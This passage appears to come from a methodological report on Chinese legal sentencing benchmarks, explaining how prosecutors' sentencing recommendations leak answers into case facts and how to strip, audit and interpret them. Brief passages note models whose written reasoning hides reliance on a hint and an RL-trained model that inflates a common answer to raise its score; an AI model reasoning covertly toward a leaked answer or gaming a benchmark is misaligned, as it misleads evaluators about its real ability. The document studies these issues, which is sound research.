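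This suggests sampling several explanations before concluding that a model has ignored the prosecutor's recommendation. But an explanation that mentions the recommendation doesn't prove that the model copied it either. Real judgments often state that the prosecution's recommendation is appropriate, and a model trained to write judgments may learn that statement as a formality. The model could include it after working out the term from the facts, or even when the input contains no recommendation.

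Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. In Zhang's case, a model that had read "ten months" might choose a baseline of twelve months and deduct 20 per cent because those figures give roughly ten months. Each step would look lawful, so a legal expert who read only that explanation would have no reason to object.

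Comparing the model's reasoning before and after an edit to the prosecutor's recommendation can expose copying. If the recommendation changes to 20 months and the model keeps the same 20 per cent deduction, it can reach 20 months only from a baseline of 25. Zhang's theft is the same in both versions, so a rise in the baseline from 12 to 25 months must have come from the recommendation.

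## Removing recommendations from the case facts

To remove sentencing recommendations from the fact field, a benchmark builder has to find them, decide how much text to cut, cut it, check the result and publish the cleaned version alongside the original. The cut has to be large enough to remove the answer, but cutting too much also removes facts that the judge relied on, such as a confession, because prosecutors often give these as reasons for the punishment they want.

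No published benchmark appears to include a rule for removing sentencing recommendations. The closest precedents come from researchers who removed other text that revealed an outcome.

### Searching for typical wording

A search has to catch every part of a recommendation: the main punishment, any fine and the position on probation. Typical wording includes:

| Chinese | Translation |
|---|---|
| 建议判处有期徒刑十个月 | "recommends a sentence of ten months' imprisonment" |
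| 并处罚金人民币五千元 | "together with a fine of 5,000 yuan" |
| 建议适用缓刑 | "recommends probation" |
| 建议在六个月至一年之间量刑 | "recommends a sentence between six months and one year" |
| 提出有期徒刑十个月的量刑建议 | "makes a ten-month sentencing recommendation" |

A simple pattern looks for 建议 ("recommend") and then for a type of punishment in the same sentence:

`建议[^。]{0,60}(有期徒刑|拘役|管制|罚金|缓刑)`

The middle part of the pattern allows up to 60 characters other than a full stop. The words in round brackets mean imprisonment, short-term detention, supervision in the community, fine and probation. The pattern misses the range in the table, which names no type of punishment, and the last example, where 建议 comes after the term. Extra patterns can cover both, but somebody has to read a record that the existing patterns missed before adding each new one.

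The program also has to delete everything from the start of the pattern match to the end of the prosecution's request. If the prosecution recommends ten months and a fine of 5,000 yuan, the match ends at the word for "fine", so deleting only the match would leave "5,000 yuan" behind.

Patterns take little enough computation to run on millions of judgments, and anyone can see why a program deleted a passage. Their main weakness is that they miss unexpected wording. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* by using a much broader rule. They were predicting which statutes apply to a case, and noticed that some case descriptions in two widely used datasets named those statutes. One Indian description mentioned sections 498A and 324 of the penal code, both of which were correct labels. Courts cite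 sections in many different ways, so they expected any precise rule to miss some citations and masked every number in the text. They accepted the loss of dates and sums of money because these seldom matter for choosing a statute.

That loss would be serious in sentencing. Masking every number in Zhang's record would hide the 8,000 yuan he stole, which is probably the most important fact about his theft. It might also leave the answer visible, because Chinese judgments commonly write prison terms in characters (十个月) and the value of stolen goods in digits (8000元). A mask that covered only digits would delete the value and leave the term.

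In *Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference*, a study of domain-name disputes, Soh (2024) removed the sections that contained the panel's reasoning and decision, then deleted the words "transfer", "cancel" and "deny", with their variants, from the remaining text. He calls the loss of some informative words a necessary trade-off, and warns that what remains, even a section called "Case Facts", may still hint at the outcome.

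Soh's results suggest that some of the words targeted for removal remained in the text. One of the topics most strongly associated with a win for the complainant includes the phrases "remedy transfer" and "respondent transferred". The first probably comes from complainants asking the panel to transfer the domain to them, much as a prosecutor asks for a ten-month sentence.

### Asking a language model to find them

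A language model can recognise a request for punishment even when the wording matches no predefined pattern. Hu and colleagues used Qwen3-Plus to extract explicit details, such as charges and fines, when scoring judgments for ChJGBench, and measured an average extraction accuracy of 99.41 per cent. Finding a recommended fine in a fact field should be about as easy.

Hints are harder to remove, as the leaks in the UK tribunal summaries showed. Watson and colleagues distinguish explicit leakage, such as a statement that a claim "succeeds", from implicit leakage, such as a remark that the tribunal did not accept some evidence. A prosecutor's recommendation of "ten months" is explicit, so a model should be better at removing recommendations than it was at removing leaks from the tribunal cases, but a request for leniency is closer to implicit leakage.

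*The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed cleaning procedure. Its benchmark, PDP-Bench, contains 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors on whether to prosecute. A model has to predict whether the prosecutor brought charges or dropped the case and, if it was dropped, on which of three grounds.

Lu and colleagues ran a pattern-based parser and a language model on the same documents. They accepted the result when the two outputs agreed; otherwise, human reviewers compared both versions with the source and kept the better one. The researchers prompted the language model to keep concrete conduct in the facts, leave out reasoning and conclusions, and invent nothing. If a document described the facts more than once, the model had to keep the last version, which the prosecutor's office had confirmed. It also had to call everyone a "suspect", because "defendant"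 and "non-prosecuted person" would reveal the decision.

A further rule, headed "No Data Leakage", bans anything else in the facts that would let a reader infer the decision. For example, if the facts state that the evidence is sufficient to establish the alleged facts, a reader can infer that the case was not dropped for insufficient evidence. Another language model, GLM-5.1, flagged suspected violations across the whole dataset, and two legal experts reviewed the flagged cases and deleted the offending text.

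This procedure would probably remove many sentencing recommendations from the case facts, although Lu and colleagues designed it to remove a different answer and the prompts do not explicitly mention recommendations. An indictment's request for punishment usually belongs with the prosecutor's conclusions, which the prompts put in a separate field.

It has two weaknesses that a sentencing benchmark should avoid. The experts reviewed only flagged cases, so anything GLM-5.1 did not flag stayed in. They also added details to some very short fact sections so that the facts would support the decision. Lu and colleagues required these additions to be minimal and objective, but someone writing facts to fit a known outcome can introduce the kind of hint the leakage rule is meant to remove.

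A model that rewrites the whole fact field may also change or drop other details. It is safer to have the model quote each passage that requests or recommends a punishment, and have an ordinary program delete those exact words. If a quotation does not match the text, the program can reject it and flag the record for manual review.

### Keeping only the court's findings

The third method is to start the fact field at the court's own findings. This avoids having to search for recommendations, but it leaves in any agreed sentence that the judge mentions there.

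It also excludes judgments without separate findings. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, keeps only criminal judgments with distinct sections for the result, the facts and the reasoning, because summary judgments may merge the facts and reasoning. The same filter could remove a large share of plea leniency cases in mainland China, where most of them go through a summary or fast-track procedure.

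The loss may be much smaller if the patterns are flexible. Su and colleagues report that the patterns they wrote for JuDGE can divide 98 per cent of a collection of millions of judgments into sections, but that figure does not measure how many of the resulting fact fields are free of recommendations.

For an existing dataset that includes the allegations, the best option is probably to run patterns and a language model together, as Lu and colleagues did, and to review a sample of the records where the two methods agree. Someone building a dataset from full judgments can use the court's findings, or clean the allegations if a judgment has no findings.

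### How much to cut from Zhang's record

In the first version of Zhang's record, the recommendation had its own sentence, so deleting that sentence was enough. Real records can be harder to edit. In the money-laundering record from AR-BENCH, the prosecution cites the defendant's surrender as a reason for the punishment it recommends, so a careless cut could remove the surrender along with the recommendation. The version of Zhang's record below has the same problem and adds a few invented details.

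| Version | Fact field |
|---|---|
| Original | On the evening of 6 March the defendant Zhang entered an unlocked office and took a laptop and cash worth 8,000 yuan in all. In 2021 a court sentenced him to four months' detention for theft. Because Zhang confessed after his arrest, returned the property and signed a plea statement, the prosecution recommends ten months' imprisonment without probation and a fine of 5,000 yuan. The defence lawyer points out that the owner got everything back and asks for less than ten months. |
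| Over-cut | On the evening of 6 March the defendant Zhang entered an unlocked office and took a laptop and cash worth 8,000 yuan in all. |
| Well-cut | On the evening of 6 March the defendant Zhang entered an unlocked office and took a laptop and cash worth 8,000 yuan in all. In 2021 a court sentenced him to four months' detention for theft. Zhang confessed after his arrest, returned the property and signed a plea statement. The defence lawyer points out that the owner got everything back. |

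The over-cut version comes from a program that deletes every sentence mentioning a punishment. This removes the recommendation, but also the confession, the return of the property, the plea and the earlier conviction. Under the sentencing steps used earlier, those details together lowered Zhang's sentence from a baseline of twelve months to 9.6. Without them, a model that reasons correctly would answer twelve and lose marks, because the benchmark's answer is still ten.

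Cutting too much text can damage other parts of a benchmark too. Hu and colleagues also score whether a model identifies mitigating circumstances, including surrender, confession, compensation and the victim's forgiveness, which it cannot do if the cleaning program has deleted the passages that mention them.

The properly edited version removes the requested term, the position on probation and the fine, but keeps the prosecution's reasons for them. It also drops "because", which would otherwise be left at the start of an incomplete sentence. A plain deletion reveals less than a marker such as "recommendation removed", from which the model could infer that the prosecution had made a specific request. The benchmark's builders can record where each deletion was made in a separate file.

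### What can survive a cut

Deleting the prosecution's sentence does not always delete its number. The table lists text that may remain and what to do with it.

| Remaining text | Leakage or fact? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "The defence asks for less than ten months" | Leakage | Delete the request and keep the reasons |
| "Zhang signed a plea statement" | Fact | Keep |
| "Zhang signed a plea statement agreeing to ten months" | Both | Keep the signing and delete the term |
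| "The prosecution requests lenient punishment" | Weak leakage | Delete the request and keep the reasons |
| "The offence carries up to three years' imprisonment" | Leakage about the law article and sentencing range | Delete |
| "The recommendation is appropriate and this court adopts it" | Leakage from the court's reasoning | Delete, and check where the fact field ends |
| "In 2021 a court sentenced him to four months' detention" | Fact | Keep |

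The case facts should include the circumstances that a judge weighs but not anyone's opinion of what the punishment should be. Zhang's confession belongs in the facts because the law treats it as a reason for a shorter sentence, even though it also helps to predict one. The defence lawyer's "less than ten months" should be removed because it reveals the prosecution's recommended sentence and gives the model an upper limit.

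Soh's study has a good example of text that predicts the result without leaking it. Phrases about "reverse domain name hijacking", an accusation that the complainant is abusing the procedure, were associated with complainants losing. After deleting the panels' findings, Soh read the five cases most strongly linked to those phrases. The panel had not found hijacking in any of them, but in all five the respondent had contested the claim, which is unusual in these disputes. The phrases indicated a real defence, which was known before the panel decided.

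A request for "lenient punishment" is harder to classify. Chinese law distinguishes 从轻处罚, a lighter sentence within the statutory range, from 减轻处罚, a sentence below that range. A request for 从轻处罚 adds little information to a record that already includes a confession. A benchmark builder who keeps general requests for leniency should at least remove requests for 减轻处罚, because they can rule out the whole normal range.

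A model may use its knowledge of the statutory range, which is public law. But a statement that Zhang's offence carries up to three years reveals that 8,000 yuan counts as a "relatively large" amount, which the model was supposed to work out. It also points towards Article 264, which the model was supposed to predict as well.

### Checking the result

People have to read a sample of the cleaned records alongside the originals. They should calculate a miss rate and an over-removal rate. The miss rate is the share of records originally containing a recommendation in which the requested punishment is still visible after cleaning. The over-removal rate is the share of records with text removed that lost a fact relevant to sentencing.

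The reviewers' sample has to include records that the program did not edit, because it may have missed recommendations in them. Suppose the program removes text from 220 of 1,000 records, and reviewers read 150 of those and 150 of the other 780. Among the edited records, they find three that still show a requested punishment and six that have lost a relevant fact. In the unedited records, they find three recommendations that the program missed.

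Scaled up, this gives about four leaking records among the 220 cut records and 16 among the 780 uncut ones. If every cut removed a real recommendation, about 236 records originally contained one, and the miss rate is 20 / 236, or 8.5 per cent. The over-removal rate is 6 / 150, or 4 per cent. Checking only the cut records would have given a miss rate of 2 per cent.

If reviewers find no leaks in 300 randomly chosen records, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below about 1 per cent. A dataset the size of JPO-Dataset could still contain up to about 200 leaking records. Kang and colleagues report an average of 217 tokens per fact field, so one person could read 300 records in roughly a day.

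Two people should read each record independently, since they may disagree about what counts as a leak. Su and colleagues had annotators judge whether documents were usable for JuDGE and excluded those on which the annotators disagreed. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.80. Excluding disputed documents is reasonable when building a dataset, but in a test of a cleaning program it would discard the hardest cases and make the program look better than it is. A third reader should settle those cases.

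A computer can then search every cleaned fact field for the sentence the court imposed. For Zhang, it would look for ten months and 5,000 yuan in characters and digits, including 十个月, 10个月, 五千元 and 5000元. Some matches will be unrelated to a recommendation, such as an earlier ten-month sentence or a stolen phone worth 5,000 yuan. To estimate how many, the builder can repeat the search using sentences from other cases with the same charge. If the true term appears in 6 per cent of the fact fields and a term from another case appears in 2 per cent, some recommendations probably remain.

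This search will miss a leftover recommendation that the court rejected, and it may miss a range that contains the true term without stating it. The program should therefore also search each record for the numbers it deleted from that record. In Zhang's case, that would find the "ten months" in the defence lawyer's reply. The copy-only baseline is another quick check, because it should score no better than its fixed guess on clean text.

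### Publishing both versions

The original and cleaned datasets should have the same cases, identifiers, and training and test sets, so that any difference in a model's score comes from the text. Pawar and colleagues compared their masked results with scores that other researchers had published on the same datasets, but could not tell whether those researchers had dealt with the leak. If both versions are available, researchers can report a score for each.

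The builder should also publish the cleaning program, a log of every deletion and a label for each record showing whether it contained an exact recommendation, a range or neither. Su and colleagues have already released JuDGE's processing code, so other researchers could add a cleaning step to it. Lu and colleagues keep a link to the source document in every PDP-Bench record, which lets readers compare a cleaned fact field with the prosecutor's original text. Watson and colleagues released their annotators' leakage judgments with their dataset. Similar labels for sentencing recommendations would let researchers test a new cleaning program without rereading the same sample.

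## What a score means with and without the recommendation

Anyone predicting Zhang's sentence should start with the prosecutor's recommendation. The prosecutor files it before trial, Zhang has agreed to it, and the judge is legally required to follow it in most cases. It is fair to ask why a benchmark should leave it out of a model's input when everyone in the courtroom has it.

If a benchmark gave models only what existed before the decision, it would keep the prosecutor's recommendation and remove the court's findings of fact, which benchmark builders treat as clean input. Liu and colleagues argue in *Legal Fact Prediction* that judges usually finalise the facts only when they reach the judgment, so litigants cannot use those facts to predict it. This strengthens the objection to removing the recommendation.

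The objection is right for forecasting. But researchers also treat benchmark scores as evidence that a model can work out a sentence from the facts and the law, and a model given the prosecutor's recommendation no longer needs to do that. Checking whether the recommended sentence is appropriate is a separate task, and it requires the recommendation.

| Task | Question in Zhang's case | Recommendation | Result to report |
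|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the decision | What will the court impose? | Keep | Gain over the copy-only baseline |
| Deriving the sentence | What do the facts and the law call for? | Strip | Score on the stripped facts |
| Reviewing the recommendation | Is ten months appropriate? | Keep | Departures caught, and false alarms |

### Forecasting the court's decision

A forecasting benchmark has to specify when the forecast is made, because that determines what information the forecaster can use. A defence lawyer may want an estimate to negotiate with before the defendant has signed anything, when there is no recommendation yet. Once the prosecutor has filed one, a forecaster can use it, but not the court's findings or a figure revised at the hearing. Judgments mix material from all these dates, so documents written before trial would be a better source. Lu and colleagues collected indictments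 for PDP-Bench from prosecutors' public websites. If researchers could match such indictments to the later judgments, they could build a proper forecasting test.

The score to beat is that of the copy-only baseline, the rule that repeats the recommended sentence. If courts impose exactly that sentence in 95 per cent of cases, a model with an exact-match score of 0.96 looks excellent but adds only 0.01. It helps to compare the gain with the room that was left:

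relative gain = (model score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score)

Here the relative gain is 0.01 / 0.05, or 20 per cent. A high relative gain would show that the model can predict when a judge will reject a recommendation and what the judge will impose instead, which would be useful to a defence lawyer. The model might still be unable to work out a sentence without the recommendation, because it could have made its predictions by adjusting the prosecutor's figure.

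### Deriving a sentence from the facts

With the recommendation removed, a high score is evidence that a model can predict roughly what sentence a court would impose from an account of the crime. Most benchmarks that present their input as "the facts" imply that their scores mean this. A high score is weaker evidence that the model gets the individual steps right. A model might predict the usual term for stealing 8,000 yuan without giving Zhang's confession any weight. Editing the confession and checking whether the prediction changes would reveal this.

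Kang and colleagues describe JPO-Dataset as a benchmark for structured prediction "rather than a complete representation of judicial decision-making in practice".

### Reviewing a recommendation

A judge in a plea leniency case has to decide whether the proposed sentence is clearly inappropriate, so a model meant to help with that decision needs the proposal as input. But a program can score very well on this task by approving every proposal. If courts depart from 2.5 per cent of recommendations, roughly the 2023 figure, a program that always answers "appropriate" agrees with the court 97.5 per cent of the time without ever identifying a bad recommendation.

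In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, courts depart from the prosecutor's recommendation in 250. A model flags 150 of these departures, along with 5 per cent of the recommendations that courts adopted, or about 488 cases. Its accuracy is 94.1 per cent, lower than the 97.5 per cent of a program that approves every recommendation, but only the model is useful to a judge. The informative measures are the share of departures it catches (60 per cent), its false-alarm rate (5 per cent) and, for the departures, how close its predicted sentence is to the court's. A judge would still have to read about four flagged cases to find one real departure.

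High marks on all three would show that the model notices what judges notice. They would not show that the judges were right.

Chinese civil cases offer a comparison because courts reject requests more often in them. In LFPBench, Liu and colleagues' dataset of 657 civil cases, the model receives the plaintiff's claims, including the sums demanded, and predicts whether the court supported each claim fully, partly or not at all. The demand is not a leak there, because the model's task is to assess it. Courts fully supported only 38.7 per cent of the 1,630 claims, so a model that predicted full support for every claim would be wrong about most of them.

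### Why departures are few and unusual

Departures matter for forecasting as well as for review because, when every case has an exact recommendation, they are the only cases in which a forecaster can beat the copy-only baseline. A test set the size of JuDGE's, with 501 cases, would contain about 13 departures at the 2023 rate. If a model identified half of them, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points, too large to rank most models. A collection the size of JPO-Dataset would contain about 510, reducing the standard error to about 2 points.

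The cases where a court still departs from the recommendation, after any revision before judgment, are an unusual sample. A court may set aside the agreed outcome because the defendant withdrew the confession or because the offence turned out to be a different one, and neither is much evidence of whether ten months was right for a theft. Overriding the prosecution on length alone takes extra work, so judges probably do it mainly when the recommendation is far off. A model that detects those large errors could still miss a recommendation that is two months too long.

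Acquittal is the most complete departure from the prosecutor's recommendation, and the rarest. Lu and colleagues cite official statistics and empirical research that put the acquittal rate in Chinese public prosecutions below 0.1 per cent since 2010.

A benchmark builder could collect every available case in which the court departed from the recommendation and only a sample of those in which the court adopted it. The overall score would then no longer estimate performance on a normal caseload, so the builder should report scores for the two groups separately. Lu and colleagues had a similar imbalance between prosecutions and dropped cases. They kept the proportions found in the published decisions and advise readers to give the scores for each class more weight than overall accuracy.

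### What stripping cannot fix

Removing the prosecutor's recommendation from the input does not remove its influence on the sentence the model must predict. If Zhang's judge would have rounded 9.6 months down to nine without the prosecutor's request for ten, a model that derives nine from the remaining record loses marks for missing the effect of a request that was not in its input.

Removing the recommendation can lower scores substantially if prosecutors' habits vary. Suppose prosecutors in one district recommend eight months for a theft like Zhang's, prosecutors in the next district recommend twelve, and courts in both districts follow the recommendations. A model that copied the recommendation would score 1 under JuDGE's scoring rule. If the records are identical once the recommendation is removed, no single answer can average more than 0.83. Even a model with flawless legal reasoning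 would therefore lose 0.17, because the recommendation also contained information about local practice.

Sentences also vary between judges. In *Punishing on a Curve*, Adi Leibovitch found that judges punish a given offence more harshly when the rest of their caseload is mild, and more leniently when it is serious. The evidence isn't from China, but a benchmark would have the same problem anywhere, because the fact field leaves out the judge's other cases.

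A lower score without the recommendation may also mean that the fact description was incomplete. Jin and colleagues' model of sentences for intentional injury took the severity of the injury from the fact description. For other circumstances, they also searched the court's reasoning and the cited laws. A benchmark has to withhold those parts, so the model's input may omit a circumstance that changed the sentence. The recommendation would have reflected that circumstance, because the prosecutor knew about it.

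A researcher could adapt a check from Chen and colleagues' system to test whether scores drop because the records lack needed information or because the model has lost a shortcut. Chen and colleagues ask a language model to rate from 1 to 10 how well the facts support a list of proposed sentencing factors, such as restitution, confession or acceptance of the plea. The model may make reasonable inferences but not speculate, and must lower its rating when information is insufficient. For a benchmark with the recommendations removed, the list would contain the factors the court relied on in its reasoning. If prediction scores fall much further on records that lack some of those factors, missing information is probably part of the explanation, although such records may also be harder for other reasons.

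A small drop in score without the recommendation is also ambiguous, because the remaining text may contain much of the same information. This may have happened when Watson and colleagues retrained their tribunal classifier.

### The prosecution's account of the facts

Even without the recommendation, the remaining text usually gives one side's version of events. By the time a case reaches court, the police and prosecutors have spent weeks or months assembling support for a charge. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) argue that the fact descriptions in judgments are prosecutorial narratives written to justify guilt. They call models' tendency to accept such narratives as objective truth "guilty bias".

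One-sided answers make this worse. According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Guilt*, the existing Chinese datasets contain only guilty verdicts, so a model trained on them never has a reason to answer "innocent". Their benchmark, LJPIV, adds the missing answer. They took three existing datasets and had a language model rewrite half of the cases so that the defendant was innocent for one of three reasons:

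- The act does not meet the definition of the crime. In one example a man fells 3 cubic metres of timber, when the crime starts at 10.
- The act was justified, for instance by self-defence.
- The defendant is not responsible, because of age or mental illness for instance. A fifteen-year-old Zhang would be innocent of theft for this reason.

Five legal annotators checked samples of the rewritten cases over five rounds and corrected the ones that made no sense. The best existing legal models scored an F1 below 0.3 on the resulting dataset. DISC-LawLLM, for example, predicted a theft charge for a shoplifter even though the facts stated that the shoplifter was under 16.

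Jeong and Lee tried to reduce the bias without training. In their system, one language model plays both a judge and a defence lawyer. At each of the three stages (offence, justification, responsibility), the judge gives a provisional view, the lawyer looks for reasonable doubt, and the judge decides again. The figures below come from a test with equal numbers of guilty and innocent cases.

| Method | Innocent defendants predicted guilty (%) | Guilty defendants predicted innocent (%) |
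|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 29.64 | 70.36 |
| Structured facts and three stages | 53.21 | 3.93 |
| The same, with the lawyer | 10.71 | 33.93 |

The first row shows no guilty bias. The model answered "guilty" for 29.64 per cent of the innocent defendants and the same percentage of the guilty ones, so it could not tell them apart. The structured prompt made it much better at recognising guilt, but also much too likely to answer "guilty" for innocent defendants. Adding the lawyer reduced one kind of error by more than it increased the other, so the total number of errors fell.

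Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many defendants are innocent. Suppose courts acquit 10 of every 10,000 defendants, their verdicts are correct and the same error rates apply. Adding the lawyer would then spare about four innocent people a guilty prediction, but the system would wrongly predict innocence for about 3,000 more guilty people, roughly 700 for each innocent person spared. Jeong and Lee open with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The system would forecast Chinese verdicts far worse with the lawyer than without.

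Jeong and Lee also collected 3,412 real acquittals from South Korean courts. A model fine-tuned on LJPIV's rewritten cases classified 82.93 per cent of these defendants as guilty, while the system with the lawyer classified 16.69 per cent as guilty. Since every defendant was acquitted, a program that always predicted "innocent" would make no errors, so the second figure means little without the error rate on guilty defendants. The first figure is more informative. Jeong and Lee attribute it to artificial cues in the rewritten cases, which the model had learned instead of the legal reasons for innocence, though the move from Chinese to Korean law may have contributed. A benchmark builder who inserted bad recommendations into ordinary cases to make up for the shortage of departures could run into the same problem.

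Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, test for the trade-off directly with 11,478 pairs of cases built from CAIL2018, covering 261 charges. They removed wording that revealed the outcome. The cases in each pair differ in one decisive condition, so the facts establish the charge in only one of them. A model that simply becomes more lenient gets the innocent case right and the guilty case wrong.

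Wang, Tian and colleagues then studied the internal activity of one model, Qwen3-8B. Using pairs that the model had judged correctly, they calculated how this activity differed between the innocent and guilty versions, and they used the difference to push cases it had wrongly judged guilty towards innocence. With directions fitted to each legal stage, the push could reverse the wrong verdict in 70.6 to 83.2 per cent of cases, but it also weakened the correct guilty verdict in the matching case. Filtering out the part of the push that most affected correct guilty verdicts reduced this damage but left most of it. Their method for lasting correction, PROSE, therefore changes the model's weights and is designed to preserve correct guilty verdicts. They report that, on both models they tested, PROSE corrected more errors without damaging the matching verdict than competing methods did.

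Their benchmark also includes records that keep the accusation but omit the evidence for it, for which the correct answer is that the charge is not established. A sentencing benchmark could include similar records. Given only "the prosecution alleges theft and recommends ten months", a model that derives sentences from facts should answer that the information is insufficient.

### Starting from evidence or from an earlier stage

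Giving the model the evidence also avoids the finished narrative. In LFPBench, Liu and colleagues compared three inputs, each with the plaintiff's claims attached. Four general-purpose models averaged 46.72 per cent accuracy from the evidence alone, 48.16 per cent when they first predicted the facts, and 50.46 per cent with the facts the court had found. The 38.5 per cent recovery that Liu and colleagues report is therefore 1.44 points of the 3.74-point gap between using the evidence alone and using the court's facts. Two models specialised in law fell from 33.16 to 29.54 per cent when they used predicted facts.

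The evidence was not entirely independent of the outcome either. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract it from the judgments, after legal experts had discarded judgments that described the evidence vaguely. A version for criminal cases would need a different source. The police and prosecutors compile the case file, so their selection of evidence would still affect the model's input.

PDP-Bench instead tests prediction at an earlier stage, when the prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. Prosecutors can drop a case on three grounds: insufficient evidence, no criminal liability, or an offence that does not need punishment. The benchmark therefore includes suspects who never appear in a court judgment. Lu and colleagues tested seven models and compared their macro-F1 with their results on CAIL2018 charges. The five strongest on CAIL2018 scored as follows.

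| Model | Charges, CAIL2018 | Four decisions, PDP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.837 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.824 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.810 | 0.641 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.736 | 0.554 |

GPT-5.4 was sixth, with 0.681 and 0.540. Every model did worse on PDP-Bench than on CAIL2018, although PDP-Bench has four possible answers and CAIL2018 has more than 200. The best F1 for any model was 0.93 on prosecutions and 0.83 on insufficient evidence, but only 0.61 on cases without criminal liability and 0.58 on offences that prosecutors chose not to punish.

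The tasks are different, and models are more likely to have seen CAIL2018 during training because it is much older, so the fall in scores can't be attributed to cleaner text. PDP-Bench also has its own hindsight problem, since prosecutors write the facts in the same document that announces their decision.

Removing giveaway wording isn't enough, as a reinforcement learning experiment by Lu and colleagues shows. They rewarded Qwen3-8B for correct decisions and raised the share of one kind of case in its training data to 55 per cent. For offences that prosecutors chose not to punish, the model's recall rose from 0.16 to 0.95 but its precision fell from 0.37 to 0.14, because it had learned to give that answer far more often. A model trained on sentencing records with the giveaway wording removed could likewise learn to answer with the most common term for each charge, which would improve its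 score without making it any better at assessing the circumstances of a case.

### Asking several judges to sentence the same case

A recorded sentence is the decision of one judge who had seen the prosecutor's recommendation. Researchers can get a different reference answer by giving the same file to many judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal-Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. It used the judges' average sentence as the benchmark because nobody knows the correct sentence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, and every model was closer to the average than the judges were.

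A model can pass this test and still be further from the correct sentence than the judges are on average, although Gazal-Ayal and colleagues conclude that a model which passes is closer to any plausible correct answer. Suppose three judges impose four, six and eight years, and a model imposes seven. The model passes because it is one year from the judges' average, while the judges are 1.33 years from it on average. But if the correct sentence is four years, the model is wrong by three years and the judges by only two on average. Being close to the average shows that a model is typical and consistent, which matters for equal treatment, but it doesn't show that the model is right.

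The study's abstract describes the cases as fictional but does not mention whether the files the judges read included a sentence requested by the prosecution. This matters for leakage because such a request could have pulled both the judges and the models towards the same number, as anchoring experiments with human judges would predict, and some of their agreement would then come from the request. If the files included no request, the judges' average is a reference answer that the recommendation did not influence, unlike any recorded sentence from a plea leniency case.

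*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study by Gazal-Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph, uses actual court sentences instead. It reports that the models' predictions correlated strongly with those sentences and were similarly severe. All the doubts about recorded sentences apply to this result, including whether the models saw a requested punishment.

Another advantage of fictional files is that researchers can change them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Different versions of the file made the defendant more or less sympathetic and the lower court's decision more or less consistent with precedent, and the model was highly sensitive to precedent. A similar experiment on sentencing could give judges and models the same theft with a request for eight months, a request for twelve,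 or no request. The judges' sentences in the version with no request would be the reference answer for a benchmark with the recommendations removed, and the other two versions would show how much the prosecutor's request changes each group's sentences. This would be hard to do at scale, because 123 judges produced reference answers for only two cases, and JuDGE's test set has 501.
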